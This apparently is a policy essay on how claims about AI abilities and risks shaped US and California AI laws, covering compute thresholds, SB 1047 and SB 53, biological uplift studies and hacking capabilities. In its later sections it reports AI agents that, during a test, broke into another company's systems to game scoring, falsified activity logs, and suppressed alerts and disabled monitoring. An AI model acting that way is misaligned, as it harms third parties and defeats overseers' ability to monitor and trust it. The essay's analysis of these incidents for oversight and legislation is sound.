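The defence is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because no test follows and nobody discovers the mistake until something goes wrong. A first filter should therefore be set low and carry light duties, and 10^25 fits that role better than 10^26. The higher threshold looked low enough in 2024, before any model had exceeded it. By December 2026 it missed some models that advanced the frontier, the models a filter most needs to catch.

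American state laws also rely on training compute more than Heim and Koessler do. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, and no official can add a model that falls below the threshold. The Assembly committee required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety documents, but only developers that had already passed the compute threshold. *SB 1047* would have let a state agency update the bill's definition every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the technology department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would then have to pass as a new law.

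The first of those recommendations is due within weeks. On 18 November 2026, sixteen days before Kaplan's article, the California Governor's office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. The department's criteria for revising the definition mostly favour keeping a simple numerical threshold, since no test of ability is as easy to apply before training. The criteria also direct the department to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, California would have a reason to follow, and New York and Illinois would have to decide whether to copy California again.

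## How have claims that play down AI's abilities or risks affected bills?

Claims that play down AI more often keep provisions or whole bills from becoming law, so the only evidence of their effect may be a deleted clause or a veto. Overstatements about AI can leave more visible traces, such as an odd definition in a law. In one case of playing AI down, though, both the claim's wording and its author's admission that it was wrong are on record.

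### The "black box" claim

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model gets from its input to its output. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the firm accurately, though the site isn't neutral, since it accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence.

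The same passage appeared in an open letter to President Biden that November. Its signers included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. The site puts the Biden letter first, but the evidence to the Lords probably came earlier, since UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives 5 September as the deadline for submitting it.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, took the claim to the US Senate on 6 December 2023, at a forum on doomsday scenarios. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told senators that the industry had "now solved this problem". His defence of open-source AI depended on this claim, because he argued that thousands or even millions of people check open code for flaws. Such checking works for ordinary software, but an AI model's code is fairly short, and the model's behaviour comes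 mostly from billions of numbers that are set during training and that nobody can read line by line. Publishing the numbers lets people use and study the model, but they can't check it the way they would check a payroll program.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and admitted that he hadn't proofread the letter and didn't care much about the issue. Casado also conceded the point when pressed. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody from the firm or among the signatories told either government that the statement was false.

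### What researchers could see inside a model

Interpretability research tries to explain how models work internally. In the autumn of 2023, its best-known result came from a small research model with a single layer. Anthropic researchers had identified several thousand meaningful patterns in it, which they call features. Commercial models are much larger and have dozens of layers.

Researchers have made progress since then. In 2024 Anthropic found about 10 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that lay close to others for Alcatraz and the film *Vertigo*. Researchers could change what the model wrote by turning features up or down.

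In late 2024, the research lab Transluce demonstrated how such work can explain a mistake. Many chatbots then answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers recorded which sentences made each part of a small open model, Llama 3.1, respond most strongly, and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the strongest responses came from parts associated with the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those parts and the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that a programmer could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without any research.

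These tools can also reveal when a model's account of its own work is wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic on a case in which Claude's output described a calculation, but researchers found "no evidence at all" that the model had done it. Such checks are useful to anyone who plans to regulate AI by requiring models to explain their outputs.

Interpretability remains an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), a long paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other institutions, describes what the field still can't do. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released its largest set of open interpretability tools, which it likened to a microscope. In September 2026, almost three years after Andreessen Horowitz called the problem resolved, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing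 at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He hoped that interpretability would help.

The firm could have made a more modest, reasonable case without claiming that the models' inner workings are understood. Open models help researchers, and Transluce could run its experiment because Meta had published Llama's weights. Some experts also argue that opacity alone is no reason to ban a technology, since people rely on each other every day without understanding each other's brains.

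### Did the claim leave a trace?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not adopt this claim. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), its report, explains that the models are called black boxes because people can't always trace how an input produces an output. The committee gave this as one reason for caution about using language models in high-stakes settings, and thought it too early to use them in critical infrastructure or the legal system.

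The committee did use other parts of the firm's evidence. It quoted the firm's warning against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, and later recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective. But Ben Brooks of Stability AI had asked for almost exactly that, and several witnesses had warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up steering their regulators. The firm plausibly influenced the recommendation, but the wording more likely came from Brooks.

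American senators also accepted one of these claims in part and contradicted another. At the end of the forum that Casado wrote for, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, accepted part of the open-source case. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) suggested that competition among open-source developers could help advance safety controls, provided that leading companies took a more modular approach. The following May, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which included Schumer, published a roadmap for legislation that contradicted Casado's claim about the black box. The senators wrote that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable". They encouraged committees to consider explainability requirements.

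In July 2024 the Biden administration decided that it had no need to restrict open-source AI for the time being (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). The letter to Biden had asked for this outcome. Lobbying for open source plausibly contributed, though Meta and many academics also wanted this outcome. It hasn't been shown that the black-box sentence itself influenced the decision. The administration could have reached the same decision without it, by finding that open models hadn't yet done enough harm to justify restrictions.

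### The case against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz was also among the leading opponents of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to test a model before release for its ability to cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and be able to shut the model down. Opponents made claims about both AI and regulation, often in the same letter.

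One claim was that AI's harms were hypothetical. Casado had told senators that people were predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data", and a year later he was still arguing in Fortune for policy based on evidence instead of "existential angst". The claim was mostly right in 2024, since no AI system had caused a catastrophe. But the bill was aimed at mass casualties and at damage of $500 million or more, so someone who dismissed human extinction could still worry about the harms it covered, such as an attack on a power grid.

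The Lords committee handled the uncertainty better. It thought that concerns about human extinction were exaggerated and that a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, was unlikely within three years. It also said that nobody could rule one out and that there were no agreed warning signs. No such catastrophe has happened so far. Casado had contrasted speculative fears with real problems such as cybersecurity, but the two overlapped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

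Critics of rules for advanced models also often said that a chatbot gave a would-be attacker little information that a web search wouldn't. Wiener's bill already excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If the critics were right, developers would still have had to pay for tests but would rarely have been liable. The critics' claim became harder to defend in 2025, when several companies added safeguards against biological misuse.

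Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a third claim in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, writing that the bill's $100 million cost threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it. The firm's evidence was that some startups had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training, but the threshold measured spending on a single model. The firm also counted only three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's lower threshold for models built on top of others, and none was from an early-stage startup. Two came from Google and Meta, and the third, by estimate, was OpenAI's GPT-4.

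The firm was right that the number of covered models would grow quickly. It compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which set speed limits that a modern smartphone would exceed. The comparison is a strong argument against setting a fixed computing threshold in law.

The objections about cost and liability were stronger than the ones about AI. A first violation could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on computing power, and later ones 30%, so a company that had spent $100 million risked $10 million and then $30 million. Developers would also have needed outside auditors every year. Large companies already have lawyers for this, but a startup would have to hire them. The firm predicted, plausibly, that anxious lawyers would advise their clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the safety documents less useful. It also argued, correctly, that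 weapons and computer crime were already illegal, but those laws punish the attacker afterwards, and Wiener wanted the developer to act beforehand.

Auditors would also have had no agreed standard for deciding whether a model was safe. Andreessen Horowitz made this point well, and it remains one of the hardest problems in the field. But it is difficult to reconcile with the firm's claim to Biden nine months earlier that researchers could see how models reach their conclusions. If they could, auditing a model would be much easier.

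The most serious objection to the bill was its effect on open-source developers. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but a company that publishes the model can't recall the copies, as the Lords committee had noted. That is a reason to worry about open models, and it is also why a duty of care would have fallen hardest on the people who release them. Meta might reasonably have stopped publishing large models if it could be liable for what a stranger did after removing the safeguards. University researchers, who can't afford to train such models themselves, would have lost the most, along with small companies that build on free models.

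The loss might also have benefited China. Since then, a16z has estimated that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI use Chinese tools. The bill can't have caused that, since it never became law, but a law that discouraged American companies from publishing models would presumably have pushed the figure higher.

Some opponents described the bill wrongly. Dozens of startup founders signed a letter, organised by the incubator Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The newsletter article *Lies and deception* quotes Wiener calling this "categorically false". At the time, the bill required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, so a developer could have been prosecuted for knowingly lying, but not for honestly failing to foresee a misuse. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury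 generally requires purposeful conduct, but still thought the threat would frighten developers.

These complaints had more effect on the bill than any claim about AI. In mid-August the Assembly removed the criminal penalty, replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board, and exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. The changes match what Andreessen Horowitz had complained about two weeks earlier. The firm plausibly influenced them, but it was not the only influence, since Anthropic had also asked for amendments.

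### What Newsom's veto message got right

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's method, based partly on claims about AI and partly on claims about how to regulate it.

| Newsom's claim | What it concerns | Later evidence |
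|---|---|---|
| Smaller, specialised models may become as dangerous as large ones, or more so | AI | Partly supports him |
| AI is "still in its infancy" | AI | Supports him, as abilities have grown greatly since |
| Regulating only the largest models could give "a false sense of security" | Regulation | Supports him on fixed thresholds |
| The bill covers "even the most basic functions" of a large system | Both | Does not support him |
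| Rules should consider whether the setting is high-risk | Regulation | Mixed |
| Rules need an "empirical trajectory analysis" | Regulation | Supports him, though he did not say how much analysis was enough |

The claim about smaller models was hedged with "may", so it wasn't a misdescription. Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models confirmed that developers can now train very capable models with less computing than the bill's threshold. Some specialised biology models could also be misused. But the models in the 2026 break-ins were general-purpose ones from the leading companies, the kind of developer Wiener had in mind.

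The claim is also a strange argument for a veto. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover both, and Newsom's veto left both uncovered. He could reply that a bad rule on large models would slow useful work without protecting anyone, but then the rule's harm to useful work would be the real reason. Newsom gave the claim as a ground for the veto, so its influence on the outcome is documented. It's harder to tell whether he would have signed a bill that also covered small models. The third paragraph of his veto message describes the industry's importance to California, and a broader bill would have upset more companies.

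Newsom's point about "basic functions" confused a model with its uses. Suppose the same model helps one customer write a birthday invitation and could help another write malicious software. Wiener's bill would have required the developer to test the model regardless of how most customers used it, since a developer can't test only the dangerous part. The bill would not have required a safety review of each invitation.

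He instead preferred rules based on where a system is deployed, which work well for software that decides who gets a loan but badly for a model that causes harm before anyone deploys it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A law about high-risk settings, such as hospitals and banks, would probably have treated that test as low-risk.

House Democrats from California who opposed SB 1047 suggested that the science wasn't ready and that developers couldn't yet do the testing the bill required. Safe Secure AI's *Setting the Record Straight*, published by the bill's supporters, replied that many leading companies had already promised the White House to do such tests voluntarily. Both sides had a point, because companies ran tests but had no agreed standard for passing them. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who spoke alongside Casado that December, called for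 better understanding of the risks and more monitoring after release. Fortune (2024) reports that she thought the existing proposals were rushed and regretted how the fight over the bill had divided researchers.

### Why SB 53 kept the compute line

Newsom had criticised regulation based on "the cost and number of computations". A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which dropped the cost criterion but still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

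The main reason is that the consequences of crossing the threshold had changed. Under SB 1047, a developer above the threshold owed a duty of care, had to be able to shut its model down, and risked large penalties. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so a crude threshold does much less damage.

Newsom had also asked a group of academics to study the question, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In their final report, in June 2025, they described training compute as the most practical available measure of a developer's investment but recommended that legislators combine it with others. SB 53 combines it with a revenue test, which protects small companies better than SB 1047's cost test did. With this test, legislators addressed the objection about startups without accepting the claim that early-stage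 startups routinely train $100 million models.

The Legislature also took up Newsom's point about small models, but only in the findings, which leave them to a possible later law. His veto message plausibly led to that passage, but it did not lead to any duties for developers of small models. The state's annual review of the definition is now the most likely way for such duties to be added.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

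In his 2023 statement, Casado also warned senators that heavy regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI, an argument that later mattered a great deal in Washington. In *The State of American AI Policy*, published in August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated a shift in federal policy from "pause AI" to "win the AI race".

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in the race with China. This argument is serious because a general-purpose model is the same product in every state, so a developer may end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. A small company also can't easily track hundreds of bills, and Casado had counted hundreds in statehouses the year before.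 The argument concerns companies that build advanced models.

The moratorium's text went much further than that. It covered laws on AI models and AI systems, using the federal definition from 2020, and laws on "automated decision systems". These included any computational process derived from machine learning, "statistical modeling" or "data analytics" that produces a simplified output, such as a score, to materially influence or replace a human decision.

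So the moratorium did cover simple statistical scoring. For example, a bank might study its old loans, work out a formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, and refuse anyone who scores under 600. A clerk could do the sums with a pencil, and lenders used such formulas decades before ChatGPT. If a state required banks to tell applicants that a computer had scored them, the moratorium would probably have blocked the requirement. But the bill exempted laws that treat AI and other methods alike, so an ordinary ban on discrimination in lending would have survived.

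State rules on loan scores could not slow the training of an advanced model, so the moratorium went further than its supporters' stated purpose required. Using "AI" for both technologies obscured this. But the drafters may have understood it. Colorado had passed a law on automated decisions in 2024 that many businesses disliked, and a broad definition would have blocked that law.

New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools defines them as processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issue a "score, classification, or recommendation". The moratorium's definition is so similar that somebody very likely copied the city's, directly or from an intermediate text. The city's drafters had made their definition broad so that employers couldn't avoid an audit by calling their software something else, but in the moratorium the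 same breadth would have helped Congress block the city's law.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The definition doesn't seem to have decided the vote. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the moratorium, was concerned about protecting children and musicians. Tennessee law protects musicians' voices from AI imitation.

The proposal to override state AI laws soon returned. That December, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) told a House committee that Congress was under pressure to adopt it in the name of innovation. The group listed harms that had already occurred, including automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud. Most had nothing to do with the race for advanced AI. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold federal money from states and directing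 the attorney general to sue over state laws that endangered America's "global AI dominance". The Daily Upside reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against federal preemption, and that Andreessen Horowitz offered Congress its own ideas for AI policy the following week. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the dispute went back to Congress and the courts.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

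The president's description of the risks changed within weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The word implies that the people who raise the danger are inventing it, which the evidence did not support two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A president may fairly think it unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and nobody can prove such a forecast right or wrong in advance.

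On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI. In early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

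No one has shown a link between any of these statements and the text of a bill. Sanders and Casar unveiled their proposed ban on superintelligence nine days after the "hoax" remark, but they gave the Hugging Face attack as their reason. The House's Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft.

The later statements may matter more to legislators, since a president who accepts guardrails might sign a bill. But drafters can't tell from them what the bill should contain. A rule requiring developers to test a model before release could count as a guardrail or as robust regulation, and the president hasn't said which.

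## Did the warnings lawmakers heard about weapons and hacking hold up?

Some of the warnings behind AI legislation came with dates that have now passed, though opponents often called the dangers hypothetical. The most precise came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, a kind of danger Amodei had also mentioned but had expected later.

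### The forecast about biology

Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts spent six months studying whether chatbots could help with the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be learned from Google or a textbook. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that that year's systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if there were no guardrails.

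He based the extrapolation on three trends. Each year, developers were using two to five times as many chips to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these trends multiply to growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. Later estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms are higher than his, ranging from threefold to sixfold. He had grounds for the forecast and hedged it, so it wasn't a misdescription, whether or not it came true.

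Amodei's hedges were lost, and he seems to have dropped one himself, though senators are often the ones who drop a witness's caveats. His words as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* include the missing pieces and the large-scale attacks but not the condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave the timing as "in as little as two years", which keeps the early end of his range and omits the later end.

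### Clauses on biological weapons

Three months later, President Biden's executive order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Amodei's warning plausibly contributed, though perhaps more through private meetings than the hearing, since he told the senators that Anthropic had already briefed US officials. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, had also mentioned similar concerns to the Senate that March.

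California's SB 53 counts "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon as one possible cause of catastrophe, but excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Amodei had made the same distinction in his testimony, between what a chatbot adds and what a search engine already offers, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that his testimony influenced the clause.

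In a press release promoting SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed to "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in the AI companies' own reporting. The act's findings also cite the expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned. Company reports on dangerous abilities therefore helped to justify the law, so their accuracy matters.

### How much does AI help a would-be attacker?

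Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a person gets from AI beyond what the internet provides. The first trials found little uplift. In January 2024 RAND published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which small teams role-played attackers planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

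OpenAI ran its own trial that month with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Critics of legislation could fairly cite these results in 2024. But both trials used models from 2023, which Amodei had already called unreliable, so they confirmed what he had said about those models but couldn't test his forecast.

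Stronger evidence for the warnings about biological weapons appeared in 2025. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) measured performance on practical questions about laboratory problems. Virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of them. In May, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

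Answering questions and writing plans is still far from doing the work, and two studies published in 2026 show how much that matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

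*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted a series of standard tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. Those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may not have helped.

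This is the best evidence on the question because it measured people's hands-on performance. It suggests that in mid-2025, when Amodei's window opened, AI could supply much of an expert's knowledge but not the practical skill to use it. The result is weaker evidence about the end of the window, because the models of 2026 are much stronger.

The fact that no such attack has happened doesn't refute Amodei's forecast either, because he assumed there would be no guardrails, and companies have since added some. But those guardrails may not work well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

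### Was Mythos hype?

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

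Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the ability to find software flaws separately from the ability to exploit them, meaning to use them to break into systems. For exploitation, the researchers combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

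The sceptics' mistake was understandable, because some of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, although it looked impressive. In April, 21 organisations together reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 level, and in May 262% more. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. One start-up reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws probably came mostly from fewer false alarms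 and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

British government testers found something similar when they tested the model's ability to attack systems. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Quinn, a technology journalist, noted that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

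California legislators heard a less careful version. Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, told them that about 50 organisations in Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. She didn't mention how much extra searching the programme had paid for, but she said that most of the value did not require the most powerful model, which is close to what Epoch AI found.

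Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told legislators that the company had done about three years of scanning in three weeks. Epoch AI quotes an earlier company claim of a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. McClellan may have been counting a different kind of work, but the legislators heard only the larger figure. He also attributed Glasswing to OpenAI.

The committees' briefing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), stated that Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Its footnote cites the British institute, but the claim came from Anthropic. The institute had tested the model on hacking puzzles and simulated attacks. The citation therefore made a company's description of its own product look to legislators like a government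 finding. No bill is known to rely on the claim.

Guru herself gave a good reason to be less alarmed about AI hacking. She said that at the end of July, intruders broke into about 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night, with no known use of AI. The equipment was reachable from the internet and lacked basic protections.

### "Escaped" and "rogue"

By the time of the hearing, the more urgent subject was what AI models had done without criminals directing them. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to figures from a later court complaint reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Anthropic then searched some 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident.

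Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the hearing, suggested that in both companies' cases the AI had escaped the "sandbox", a test environment sealed off from the outside world. That is a fair description of OpenAI's case, but as Guru pointed out, it is wrong for Anthropic's. An outside contractor had left the internet connection open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none.

The distinction matters to anyone drafting a rule because the obvious remedy for an escape is a stronger barrier, whereas Anthropic's tests needed someone to check that the barrier existed.

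"Rogue" is a more misleading word, because it suggests that the software turned on its makers for reasons of its own. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) put it in quotation marks, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, spoke of "rogue models" without them. The agents were cheating on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that most of them seemed to be trying to learn how it was scored, while Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that they were after the answers.

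The word has some basis, though. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. An agent that breaks into a company to do well on a test can also do as much damage as one with hostile goals, but a law that covered only AI with hostile goals would not apply to it.

OpenAI's description erred in the other direction. John Lindsay, who works on security policy there, told the committees that AI's new hacking abilities did not mean that a model "independently chooses a target". He then described an incident in which nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's Office of Emergency Services, described all the incidents more accurately, saying that "there was no attacker" and that no human had directed the intrusions.

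People had nevertheless set up the conditions for the attack. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and Snow said it had noticed similar misbehaviour in the weeks before. Boone (2026) wrote in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the AI had hacked another company "on its own", which was true of the attack but left out the preparation. The outside investigators could not supply this information because, according to Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had responded.

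The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrongly stated in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July. Lindsay called the model an internal-only research prototype. Someone who believed the Pennsylvania account might think that a law requiring safety checks before release would have prevented the attack, but such a law would not yet have applied to the unreleased prototype.

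### Does the break-in fit SB 53?

California's SB 53 already required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law defines the term in four ways, and an incident has to meet only one of them. These definitions can be compared with what investigators and the companies reported about Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
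| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury | No. Nobody reported any injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No. This needs more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported any injury |
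| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Three of the four require harm that has already happened, in one case on a large scale. The last is a warning signal and the only one that could apply here.

Among other conditions, the fourth kind requires the model to use deception against its own developer, and falsified logs look like deception. Under the text in AGORA, the deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so this exception probably doesn't apply. Mission Local summarises the condition more broadly, as a rule that the incident must happen outside an evaluation, which would exclude the break-in.

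It is hard to judge whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents took test material and a few datasets from a software company, which is far less harm than 50 deaths. An official could answer that the test concerns risk, not damage, and that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. The break-in involved both, and agents that could break into a software company might also break into a hospital.

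The state decided that the break-in did not qualify. Snow told the hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", but didn't explain which part of the definition he meant. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. That reading is defensible, but the text doesn't require it.

The legislators may not have known that SB 53 might have covered the event they were discussing. Their committee's briefing misdescribed the state law. It said the law required reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out deception, the one part that might have applied. Bauer-Kahan, who said the law left "gaping holes", also discussed only the numerical thresholds.

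She also said it was no secret that no company met the thresholds when SB 53 passed. If she meant training compute, that was probably wrong, because xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations that February.

SB 53's compute threshold for frontier models leaves a separate gap in reporting. Guru told the committees that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report that model's incident even if people had died.

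Bargaining in the last weeks before the law passed may partly explain the narrow definition. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that late amendments limited which safety problems employees could report with legal protection, after discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies and advocacy groups. It has not been shown whether anyone in those discussions argued that such incidents were hypothetical.

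Senator Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, and he has a case. The bill counted a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, as a reportable safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 has a similar condition about risk but also requires proof of deception.

### A request, a lawsuit and no amendment yet

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential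 information".

This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents accessed five customer datasets, and would no longer require a death. But because of the word "and", it would not cover an agent that shut down a town's water pumps without compromising confidential information. Nor would it cover an agent that attacked only its own developer. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protection of developers' internal controls.

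The company made its request ten days before the Legislature's last day for passing bills that year. In late October, legislators questioned AI executives again and called for a broad set of new rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed the reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to fix. Any amendment would have to start as a new bill in the newly elected Legislature, which convenes on 7 December.

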